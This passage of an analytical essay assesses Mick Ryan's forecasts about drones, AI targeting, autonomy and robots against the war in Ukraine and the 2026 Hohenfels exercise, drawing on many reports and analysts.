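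Pilots changed frequencies and used other drones to relay the signal. The jammers then covered more frequencies. In 2024 Russia began to field FPVs that use a very thin glass fibre instead of radio. The fibre unwinds from a spool on the drone and carries the commands and the picture. Jamming has no effect on this link, and radio detectors give no warning because the drone emits no radio signal. The drone can also land beside a road and wait for a vehicle. But the spool adds weight, the fibre can snag or break, and its length limits the drone's range.

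Ukraine built fibre-optic drones too. By September 2025 Russia was increasing production again, according to an Institute for the Study of War assessment reported by RBC-Ukraine. Defenders turned to physical measures such as shotguns and nets over supply roads. Other developers kept the radio link and added software that steers the drone through the last part of its flight after the link fails. None of these steps gave either side a lead that lasted for years, which fits Ryan's word "transient".

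### Who learned faster?

Ryan also expected that armies would have to reorganise to keep learning, and Ukraine did. In 2024 it made its Unmanned Systems Forces a separate branch of the armed forces. The change began in small units. Lieutenant Colonel Oleh Huit, for example, whom Zelensky decorated in January 2026, bought his first drones in the summer of 2022 and organised their use within a platoon. Early in 2023 he set up a strike drone company, which grew into a regiment, and he now commands a brigade.

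Ukraine has since built drone units at every level from platoon to brigade, according to *Organisational Evolution and Strategic Adaptation* (Molloy, 2026), a guest article for Ryan's newsletter. Molloy thinks the more important innovation is the short path from a problem at the front to a new design, with operators, developers and manufacturers in constant contact. This is good evidence for Ryan's view that organisation matters as much as equipment. It is weaker evidence for his faith in professional education, because *I Saw Ukraine's Rapid Adaptation Cycle in Action* (Hoagland, 2026) attributes the learning to the daily need to survive.

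Russia learned from Ukraine. Ukrinform quotes Syrskyi saying that the Russians "followed our path" and created their own uncrewed forces, with 80,000 people and plans for 165,500 in 2026. He also reported in May 2026 that Russia was deploying four more regiments, 24 battalions and 162 batteries against Ukrainian strike drones.

Analysts disagree about who is ahead, partly because they are assessing different parts of the war. In September 2026 Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the U.S. Army Backing Off on Drones?* that Ukraine was adopting cheap uncrewed systems faster than its much larger adversary, with software updates every six weeks. Two months later, Ryan reported from Kyiv in *Return to Ukraine* (2026) that Russia held the advantage in strategic strike, meaning long-range attacks on cities, power supplies and industry.

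Ryan wrote that Russia was by then launching nearly 300 Shaheds a day. Ukraine had been shooting down these Iranian-designed long-range attack drones with cheap interceptor drones, in record numbers in January. Russia responded with jet-powered versions that many of the interceptors cannot catch. Ukraine's prime minister expected as many as 6,500 of them in November, according to *Russia could launch 6,500 jet-powered Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in November* (Myronyshena, 2026). Ukraine also lacked Patriots, the American missiles it relies on against ballistic missiles. Some of the people Ryan met thought Russia was modernising its strike weapons faster than Ukraine and its partners could respond, a difference he calls a "strike adaptation gap".

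His sources want more Western help, so they have a reason to stress the danger, but their explanation is convincing. Ukraine can design and build air defences, but many components come from abroad and arrive slowly. Ryan asks whether the gap shows the limits of Ukrainian adaptability. If it does, it also limits the book's thesis, because an army can have the better idea and still wait months for the parts. Russia is also under pressure. Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* (2026) reports that Ukrainian strikes on refineries and transport forced it to begin overhauling its air defences.

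### The exercise in Germany

*War Transformed* urged Western forces to adapt before a war, and by 2026 they had four years of Ukrainian experience to learn from. In April and May that year, about 3,500 American soldiers, mostly from an armoured brigade, took part in the Combined Resolve exercise at Hohenfels in Bavaria. Drone operators from Ukraine's 412th "Nemesis" unit reinforced the opposing force. They found the American vehicles within minutes, helped by the dust these raised, and simulated strikes followed. The Ukrainians eliminated the brigade, and controllers had to return vehicles to play to keep the exercise going.

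This account comes from *"We Fight Differently" Is Not a Plan* by Andreasen (2026), the US officer who coordinated the Ukrainians' participation. He admits that he expected the Americans to lose and hoped the result would wake the Army up. He also says the exercise placed artificial limits on the Ukrainians. He credits their victory mainly to how they fought, with specialised crews who talked directly to other units and shared one picture of the battlefield in DELTA.

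Captain Allan Watson, who commanded one of the American companies, gives a different view in Task & Purpose's *My unit took on Ukraine's 'Nemesis' drone hunters. Here's what really happened*. His soldiers lacked the counter-drone equipment they wanted, and they had to enter a training area of 14 by 27 kilometres through its only gate, with drones already overhead. Within hours they began to spread out and hide their Bradley fighting vehicles under heavy trees. Later they avoided the roads and drove through steep gullies. They still lost vehicles, but Watson says the skies cleared of drones when they manoeuvred against the operators, and he rejects the idea that armour is obsolete. His account suggests that the soldiers, whom the Army had sent unprepared, adapted well once they faced the drones.

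Other exercises had produced similar warnings. In an earlier NATO drill, RBC-Ukraine reported, a small Ukrainian unit "destroyed" 17 armoured vehicles in half a day. The American response to Combined Resolve has been mixed. Horowitz notes that the Army is ending the experimental role of a battalion meant to speed up drone adoption, and that Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll, who championed drones, has resigned. But the administration has requested around $55 billion for the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group.

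Ryan (2026), in *We Need to Do Better*, calls the American defeat "a failure of humility and leadership" as well as one of technology. He asks whether Australians would have done better and answers with a "resounding 'no'". He says Australia's Defence Department began formally studying the lessons of Ukraine only in the past year, and that it prefers small numbers of complex, expensive drones. The Australian Army has no drone units in its battalions, brigades or two divisions. Ryan wants drone platoons in combat units and an army reserve brigade converted to autonomous warfare.

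Ryan has an interest here, since the Lowy Institute's version of the article discloses that he is a consultant to the drone company Skydio. He also doesn't mention that some of the officers he now finds too slow presumably passed through the training and education institutions he led.

### Evolution or revolution?

Some analysts think these changes are smaller than they seem. In Military Times' *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (2023), the political scientist Stephen Biddle compared losses in Ukraine with those in the world wars. Russia and Ukraine each lost more than half their initial tanks in the first year and a half. Germany lost 113 per cent of its opening stock in 1943, yet few people called the tank obsolete. Biddle estimated that Ukrainian artillery, using drones to find targets, inflicted about eight casualties per hundred rounds, compared with three in the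 Second World War and two in the First. He saw this as part of a long, steady trend. He argued that armies spread out and take cover in response to new weapons, which therefore never do as much damage as their performance on paper suggests.

Biddle's explanation has held up better than his figures. He assumed that artillery caused 85 per cent of Russian casualties, but within two years the commanders Lee cites were attributing nearly the same share to drones. Tank losses are also an ambiguous measure, because an army that keeps its tanks out of reach loses fewer but also gets less use from them. Yet drones hit more than 2 million targets in 2026 without restoring movement to the front, which is roughly what one would expect from Biddle's argument about cover and dispersal.

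Stacie Pettyjohn reached a similar conclusion in *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024), written for the Center for a New American Security. She observed that most drones in Ukraine had human pilots, worked without a common network and were too small to have more than local effects. She also thought neither army had gained a decisive advantage because both adapted quickly.

In 2025, Salinas and LeVay argued that drones were at the forefront of a military revolution, but they have since changed their minds. Their *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?* (2026) compares drones to medieval cavalry, which they say dominated because the states that once trained disciplined infantry had collapsed. They argue that drones similarly flourished in Ukraine because Russia failed to coordinate its tanks, infantry and aircraft, and the front stopped moving. They expect drones to be "dangerous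 but limited" against an army that could move fast and control the air.

Two months after they published, an American armoured brigade tried to manoeuvre at Hohenfels and lost. Andreasen cites the result against them. It does weaken their case, though a small training area is a poor test of what a whole army could do with its air force. Watson's experience of hunting the drone crews supports them. Against them, a Carnegie Endowment (2026) paper argues that the changes in Ukraine, taken together, do meet the criteria for a revolution in military affairs.

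Ryan is closer to the sceptics than his language about revolutions suggests. He agrees with Biddle and Pettyjohn that countermeasures wear down a technical lead, and Salinas and LeVay's claim that institutional adaptation decides whether change is revolutionary fits the argument of *War Transformed*. He disagrees with Biddle about how much armies should change now. Biddle thinks the war as fought gives only weak support for dramatic change, while Ryan wants new units at every level and soldiers trained as well against drones as they are in handling their weapons. After Hohenfels, Ryan has the stronger case for armies that may have to fight on land against an enemy with many drones.

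### Would it carry over to the Pacific?

Ryan concedes that the distances in the Pacific would change how forces use drones, but he expects short-range drones to matter on the islands where armies might fight. He also thinks China could field a denser network of sensors and weapons than Nemesis had in Germany. He warns that China could even attack Australian bases before the army left home, using drones of the kind sold in shopping malls and explosives stolen from mining sites.

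The lessons about detection should carry over most easily, because ships, airfields and headquarters are easy to spot anywhere. The use of large numbers of cheap drones is harder to transfer. Shashank Joshi, then defence editor of *The Economist*, pointed out in the ChinaTalk discussion that a drone with long range, a large payload and resistance to weather and jamming is a cruise missile, even if a fairly cheap one. FPV drones are useful on a beach but not across hundreds of kilometres of sea. Ukraine's uncrewed boats are a better precedent for the waters around Taiwan, although they attacked Russian ships in an enclosed sea.

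Adaptation may be the hardest part to repeat. Ukraine's crews could work with developers and factories in their own country, and they have had years to improve. Troops on an island under blockade might have to fight with whatever they had brought.

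## Has Ukraine borne out the expectations about AI, autonomy and the place of human soldiers?

Ryan's expectation that AI would become a partner in war has partly come true, but infantry have not disappeared, as he suggested they might. By late 2026, AI was steering many drones through the last part of their flight and helping Ukrainian forces find targets, though people still chose nearly all of them. Robots were carrying supplies and wounded soldiers near the front, but infantry still held it.

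### Four levels of autonomy

Ukraine has no legal definition of an autonomous weapon, and Ukrainians often use "autonomous" for any uncrewed machine, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. Four arrangements need separating:

- **Remote control:** a person steers the machine throughout.
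- **Terminal guidance:** a person chooses the target, and software steers the drone through the last part of its flight.
- **Target finding:** software searches video or other data and proposes targets, and a person decides whether to attack.
- **Full autonomy:** the machine selects a target and attacks it without anyone's approval.

Remotely controlled drones take a lot of people to operate. *Empowering the Edge*, a February 2024 paper by Ryan and the retired US Air Force general Clint Hinote, noted that FPV drones and many naval drones needed at least one operator each, and often more.

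It also depends on a radio link that the enemy can jam. Euromaidan Press reports that Max Makarchuk, head of AI at Ukraine's defence technology accelerator Brave1, said the share of drones hitting their targets was constantly falling. He was preparing for a front with no connection between pilot and drone. Software that recognises the target on board needs neither a radio link nor a fibre-optic cable. DroneXL (2026) gives this as the main attraction of AI targeting for both armies.

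The pilots' safety is another reason. Their radio signals give away their positions, and Ryan reported in CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War* that by late 2025 Russia was concentrating on Ukrainian drone control centres. If a drone can find its own way, its crew can stop transmitting after takeoff.

In 2018 Ryan thought armies might have to delegate decisions to machines "out of necessity", because war would become too fast and complex for people. In Ukraine that necessity did arise, but mostly because of jamming.

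### Terminal guidance

With terminal guidance, the operator locks the software onto a target in the camera's picture and the software keeps steering the drone towards it, so cutting the link between operator and drone in the last seconds no longer saves the target. Russia began using machine vision on its Lancet attack drones in 2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. In mid-2025 the institute judged that such drones still relied on people to tell one target from another.

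In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, only about half a per cent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. In September 2025 the manufacturer Vyriy announced mass production of an FPV drone with a guidance module as standard (Litnarovych, *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones*). Larger fixed-wing drones followed in the spring of 2026 and began hitting supply convoys in a zone extending about 240 kilometres behind the front (Axe 2026, *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*). The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* counts more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems in use. The ministry wants every drone at the front to have such software, so some evidently still lack it.

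Autonomous navigation software seems to make drones much more likely to hit their targets. CSIS puts the success rate at 10 to 20 per cent without it and 70 to 80 per cent with it. On average, an army therefore needs five to ten drones for each hit without the software and fewer than two with it. These figures come from interviews with officers and manufacturers, who have reasons to be enthusiastic, and users expect the drone to land within a "reasonable radius", not on an exact point. But even half that improvement would produce more hits than doubling the number of drones. Training is also much shorter with the software, at between 30 minutes and a day.

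Axe thinks AI has largely solved the jamming problem. If so, Russia and Ukraine will look for other defences, such as dummy targets, which LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) discusses alongside the declining effect of jamming. CSIS found that the AI software could see through some decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, but that developers had to keep retraining it as the enemy changed its methods. The contest is moving from radio signals towards the appearance of targets, and Ryan's idea of signatures covers both.

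Speed matters more in air defence, where Russia's newest jet-powered Shaheds fly at 500 to 600 kilometres an hour, leaving a human pilot little time to steer an interceptor into one. In June 2026 Ukraine announced a combat test in which the operator selected the target with one click and software handled 95 per cent of the interception, from launch to impact, according to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026). Varenikova's *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier* (2026) reports that Ukraine had by then brought down dozens of Russian drones with AI-driven systems. That is a small number compared with the roughly 35,000 Shaheds a year that Russia could make by late 2025, according to a Ukrainian intelligence briefing that Ryan cites in his CSIS paper.

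### Finding targets and deciding faster

Ukraine's DELTA system combines a live map with pictures and positions of enemy units, which soldiers can enter from a phone. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine says the AI in DELTA's video module detects 70 per cent of the enemy equipment on screen and takes 2.2 seconds per item. The ministry doesn't give a rate of false alarms, which makes those figures harder to judge. Another program, GIS Arta, checks a reported target, generates options that fit the commander's priorities and suggests how to attack the target. Other software searches intercepted Russian communications and group chats. CSIS says AI has replaced 99 per cent of the human labour in this kind of sound and text analysis.

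Using software to sort more information than people can absorb is the part of human-machine teaming that has worked closest to what Ryan described in 2018. The reported gain in speed is large. Hinote and Ryan put the time from detecting a target to engaging it at about three to five minutes. But their figure comes from a RUSI study of the war's first five months, before Ukraine had widely adopted AI, so cheap drones and shared maps probably contributed more to the gain than AI did.

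Ryan wrote in the book that acting at the right time would always matter more than acting fast. Kasapoglu, writing for the Hudson Institute, argues nearly the opposite, that "hyperwar" favours the side that processes information and strikes faster. Small engagements support Kasapoglu, because a targeted truck can leave in five minutes and defenders who miss a fast Shahed get no second chance. Ryan himself, writing with Hinote, attributes part of the failure of Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive to Russian electronic warfare, which slowed Ukrainian strikes.

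Ryan's expectations match whole campaigns better. Both armies now strike within minutes, but neither has turned this speed into a decisive advance. So far, it has affected survival near the front much more than the outcome of the fighting. Ukraine's breakthrough in Kursk in 2024 depended on secrecy and on attacking where Russia had few drones. Faster strikes also make it harder to gather troops for an attack of any size.

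### Machines that choose their own targets

The earliest reported case of full autonomy in this war took place around mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine, but only became public with New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). Ten quadcopters cut their communication links, searched an area with onboard AI and attacked what they found. Piloted drones then inspected the results, which were "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*. The account comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker who has an interest in making drones look impressive, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it.

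Russia has probably gone further. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, published in April 2026, concludes that Russia has likely used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. Ukrainian engineers who took apart captured V2Us found enough computing power for onboard AI but no equipment for communicating with an operator. The drones also flew in groups, apparently recognising each other by painted markings.

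On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia. According to *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), Russian operators had sent the drone to that station and left its software to pick the exact target there, most likely propane tanks. The drone hit a wall and exploded.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the evidence from Kramer's investigation. The drone had no antenna, flew in a group of about six that emitted no radio signals, and carried a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars. This does not prove that the drone could select a target, because a drone can use the same computer to stay on course by comparing the ground with stored images. The important evidence is the code, which showed what kinds of target the developers had trained it to recognise, but this evidence comes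 from Ukrainian officials. Nvidia confirmed the type of computer from photographs of two other drones.

Mykhailo Fedorov, the defence minister whom President Zelensky dismissed in the summer of 2026, said Ukraine had tested its own self-targeting drone in strikes on occupied Crimea but had not mass-produced it (Kramer, 2026, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*). Fully autonomous drones have therefore been used in the war, but their documented use is tiny compared with that of the millions of drones flown by pilots. Their success rate is unknown, though some of the Russian test drones in Zaporizhzhia failed to explode.

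### Who approves a strike?

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine says that a human operator makes the final decision on the target and the attack. With terminal guidance, the operator makes that decision before the last part of the flight, and nobody can change it if jamming then cuts the link. With the new interceptor, the operator makes it with a single click. These are real decisions, but they give the operator less chance to reconsider than a pilot who steers all the way to the target.

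One of Ryan's six propositions is that ethical and creative decisions, by people and by human-machine teams, will underpin military effectiveness. Ukraine's experience supports a weaker claim, that an army can gain a great deal from AI while people still choose the targets. It hasn't shown that having people choose them makes the army more effective. If self-targeting drones turn out to need no pilots and hit as often as piloted ones, commanders will have a strong practical reason to let the drones choose.

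The Zaporizhzhia attack also shows that human involvement doesn't make a strike ethical, since people chose the petrol station. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been testing its autonomous drones on fuel pumps, propane tanks and recruitment centres. Some experts he cites argue that a weapon able to examine its target is safer than an unguided shell. The Red Cross replies that machines should not interpret the laws of war. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out that blame may also be hard to assign, because a drone without a link to an operator may leave no operator's log or video for investigators.

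Ryan's condition in 2018 was that a country's people and elected representatives should approve such weapons first. Neither side waited for that approval. If Kokhanovskyy's account is right, Ukrainians learned of their army's test two years after it happened.

### Robots and infantry on the ground

In December 2024 Ukraine's Khartiia brigade attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and first-person-view (FPV) drones and no infantry. Some drones watched or laid mines, other machines blew themselves up against their targets, and ground robots with machine guns gave supporting fire (CSIS; Boyer 2025, *Ukraine's Uncrewed Air and Ground Systems Teaming Marks a Watershed Moment*). The attack destroyed the positions, and the surviving robots drove back behind Ukrainian lines. People steered all the machines remotely, so the brigade kept its soldiers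 out of danger but did not much reduce its need for them.

Ukraine supplied its forces with 15,000 ground robots in 2025 and planned another 25,000 for the first half of 2026, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor's *Unmanned Tech Brief Inaugural Edition*. Most carry supplies or evacuate the wounded, which is important because vehicles can hardly move within 15 kilometres of the front and soldiers have to march to their positions. In 2018, Ryan expected robots to take over this kind of work first.

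Accounts of robots in combat differ. In autumn 2025, Defense One (2025) quoted the land warfare analyst Jack Watling as saying that Ukrainian forces had come to regard armed ground robots as the ideal way to assault an isolated position. In November, after a visit to Ukraine, Ryan wrote that some people he had met there thought combat robots had been less successful than hoped, except for resupply and evacuation. Both may be right, because Watling describes a method that works once drones have cut a position off, while Ryan's contacts were judging results across combat units.

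Ukraine has captured at least one Russian position with machines alone, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, but holding a position is harder. Ryan wrote in the same CSIS paper that nearly every Ukrainian brigade had one or two drone battalions, but all of them kept three to five infantry battalions. Russia, too, was still taking ground with infantry, in teams of two to four men or sometimes a single soldier under a thermal blanket. These counts don't include the number of soldiers in each battalion, and Ryan was writing before the large deliveries of 2026. Still, armies probably wouldn't keep this many infantry battalions if machines could do their job, and Rob Johnson's doubt about replacing infantry has held up so far.

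Fedorov disagrees. He told Kramer that sensors, automatic gun turrets and drones could replace most front-line infantry, an idea that some experienced generals call fanciful. YAC News' *Fedorov, architect of Ukraine's Army of Drones, launches an Army of Robots* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he launched an "Army of Robots" project, which aims to take a Russian position without infantry within a year. The goal suggests that attacks by machines alone were still far from routine.

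### Counting the robots in a 2030 battlegroup

In 2018, Ryan forecast that a battlegroup would have about ten robots for each soldier, so one with 300 soldiers would have about 3,000 robots. Whether Ukraine is near that ratio depends on which machines count as robots. The calculations below use the production estimate for 2026 and the ground-robot figures from Ukraine's Arms Monitor.

| Machines counted | Number | Battlegroups they could equip |
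|---|---|---|
| All FPVs Ukraine expected to make in 2026 | 8–9 million | about 2,700–3,000 |
| One month's share of those FPVs | about 670,000–750,000 | about 220–250 |
| Ground robots supplied in 2025 or planned for the first half of 2026 | 40,000 | about 13 |

If every expendable drone counts, Ukraine passed Ryan's ratio years early. But an FPV drone usually flies once, which makes it closer to ammunition than to a member of a team. The monthly figure is fairer because it resembles the stock a unit might have in hand, and it is still very high.

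The total is much smaller if it includes only machines that a unit keeps. Forty thousand ground robots would equip about 13 battlegroups, or some 4,000 soldiers, if Ukraine delivered them all and lost none. Ukraine does lose them, because Russia deliberately attacks them with FPV drones. Reusable reconnaissance and bomber drones would raise the total, but units lose many of those too.

A bigger obstacle is finding enough people to operate the machines. At one operator each, 3,000 robots would need 3,000 people, but the battlegroup has 300. In early 2025, CSIS found that autonomous navigation for ground robots was largely unexplored in Ukraine and that drone swarms had not got past small experiments. Ukraine's Arms Monitor has since reported a claim that one operator can control up to ten attack drones, which is Ryan's ratio, but the claim concerns a concept that is still far from a working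 battlegroup. The forecast has at least three years left. An army with Ukraine's factories could collect enough machines for one such unit now, but it would still need a way for 300 people to operate them.

### Ryan's view since the invasion

In February 2024, Ryan still expected a dramatic change in the ratio of humans to uncrewed systems. He and Hinote wrote in their paper that it would soon "flip", and that many machines would become partners to soldiers and not just tools. They attributed the transformation of war to the combination of drones with networks of civilian and military sensors and with digital command systems that reach the lowest ranks, not to drones alone. They expected AI to help with planning and with assigning tasks, and junior leaders near the fighting to use the information it gave them to make "rapid, lethal decisions".

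By November 2025 he was more cautious. Drones, he wrote, "do not replace human capacity—they extend it", and their inability to hold ground was one of the enduring truths of war. He warned that much of the data on drones came from drone units, which are always looking for resources, and that with better defences, drones might never regain their early dominance. AI was not among the paper's seven findings, but in March 2026 Ryan (2026), in *A Strategic Learning Deficit*, listed the "deep implementation" of AI among the Ukrainian forces' four priorities for the year.

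Ryan still supports the military use of machines. After the exercise at Hohenfels, he called for Australian drone platoons and a reserve brigade for autonomous warfare. But he has given up, at least for now, the idea that machines might make the infantry unnecessary. Neither the 2024 paper nor the 2025 paper discusses whether a machine should ever approve its own strike, a question that the drones over Zaporizhzhia have since made urgent.
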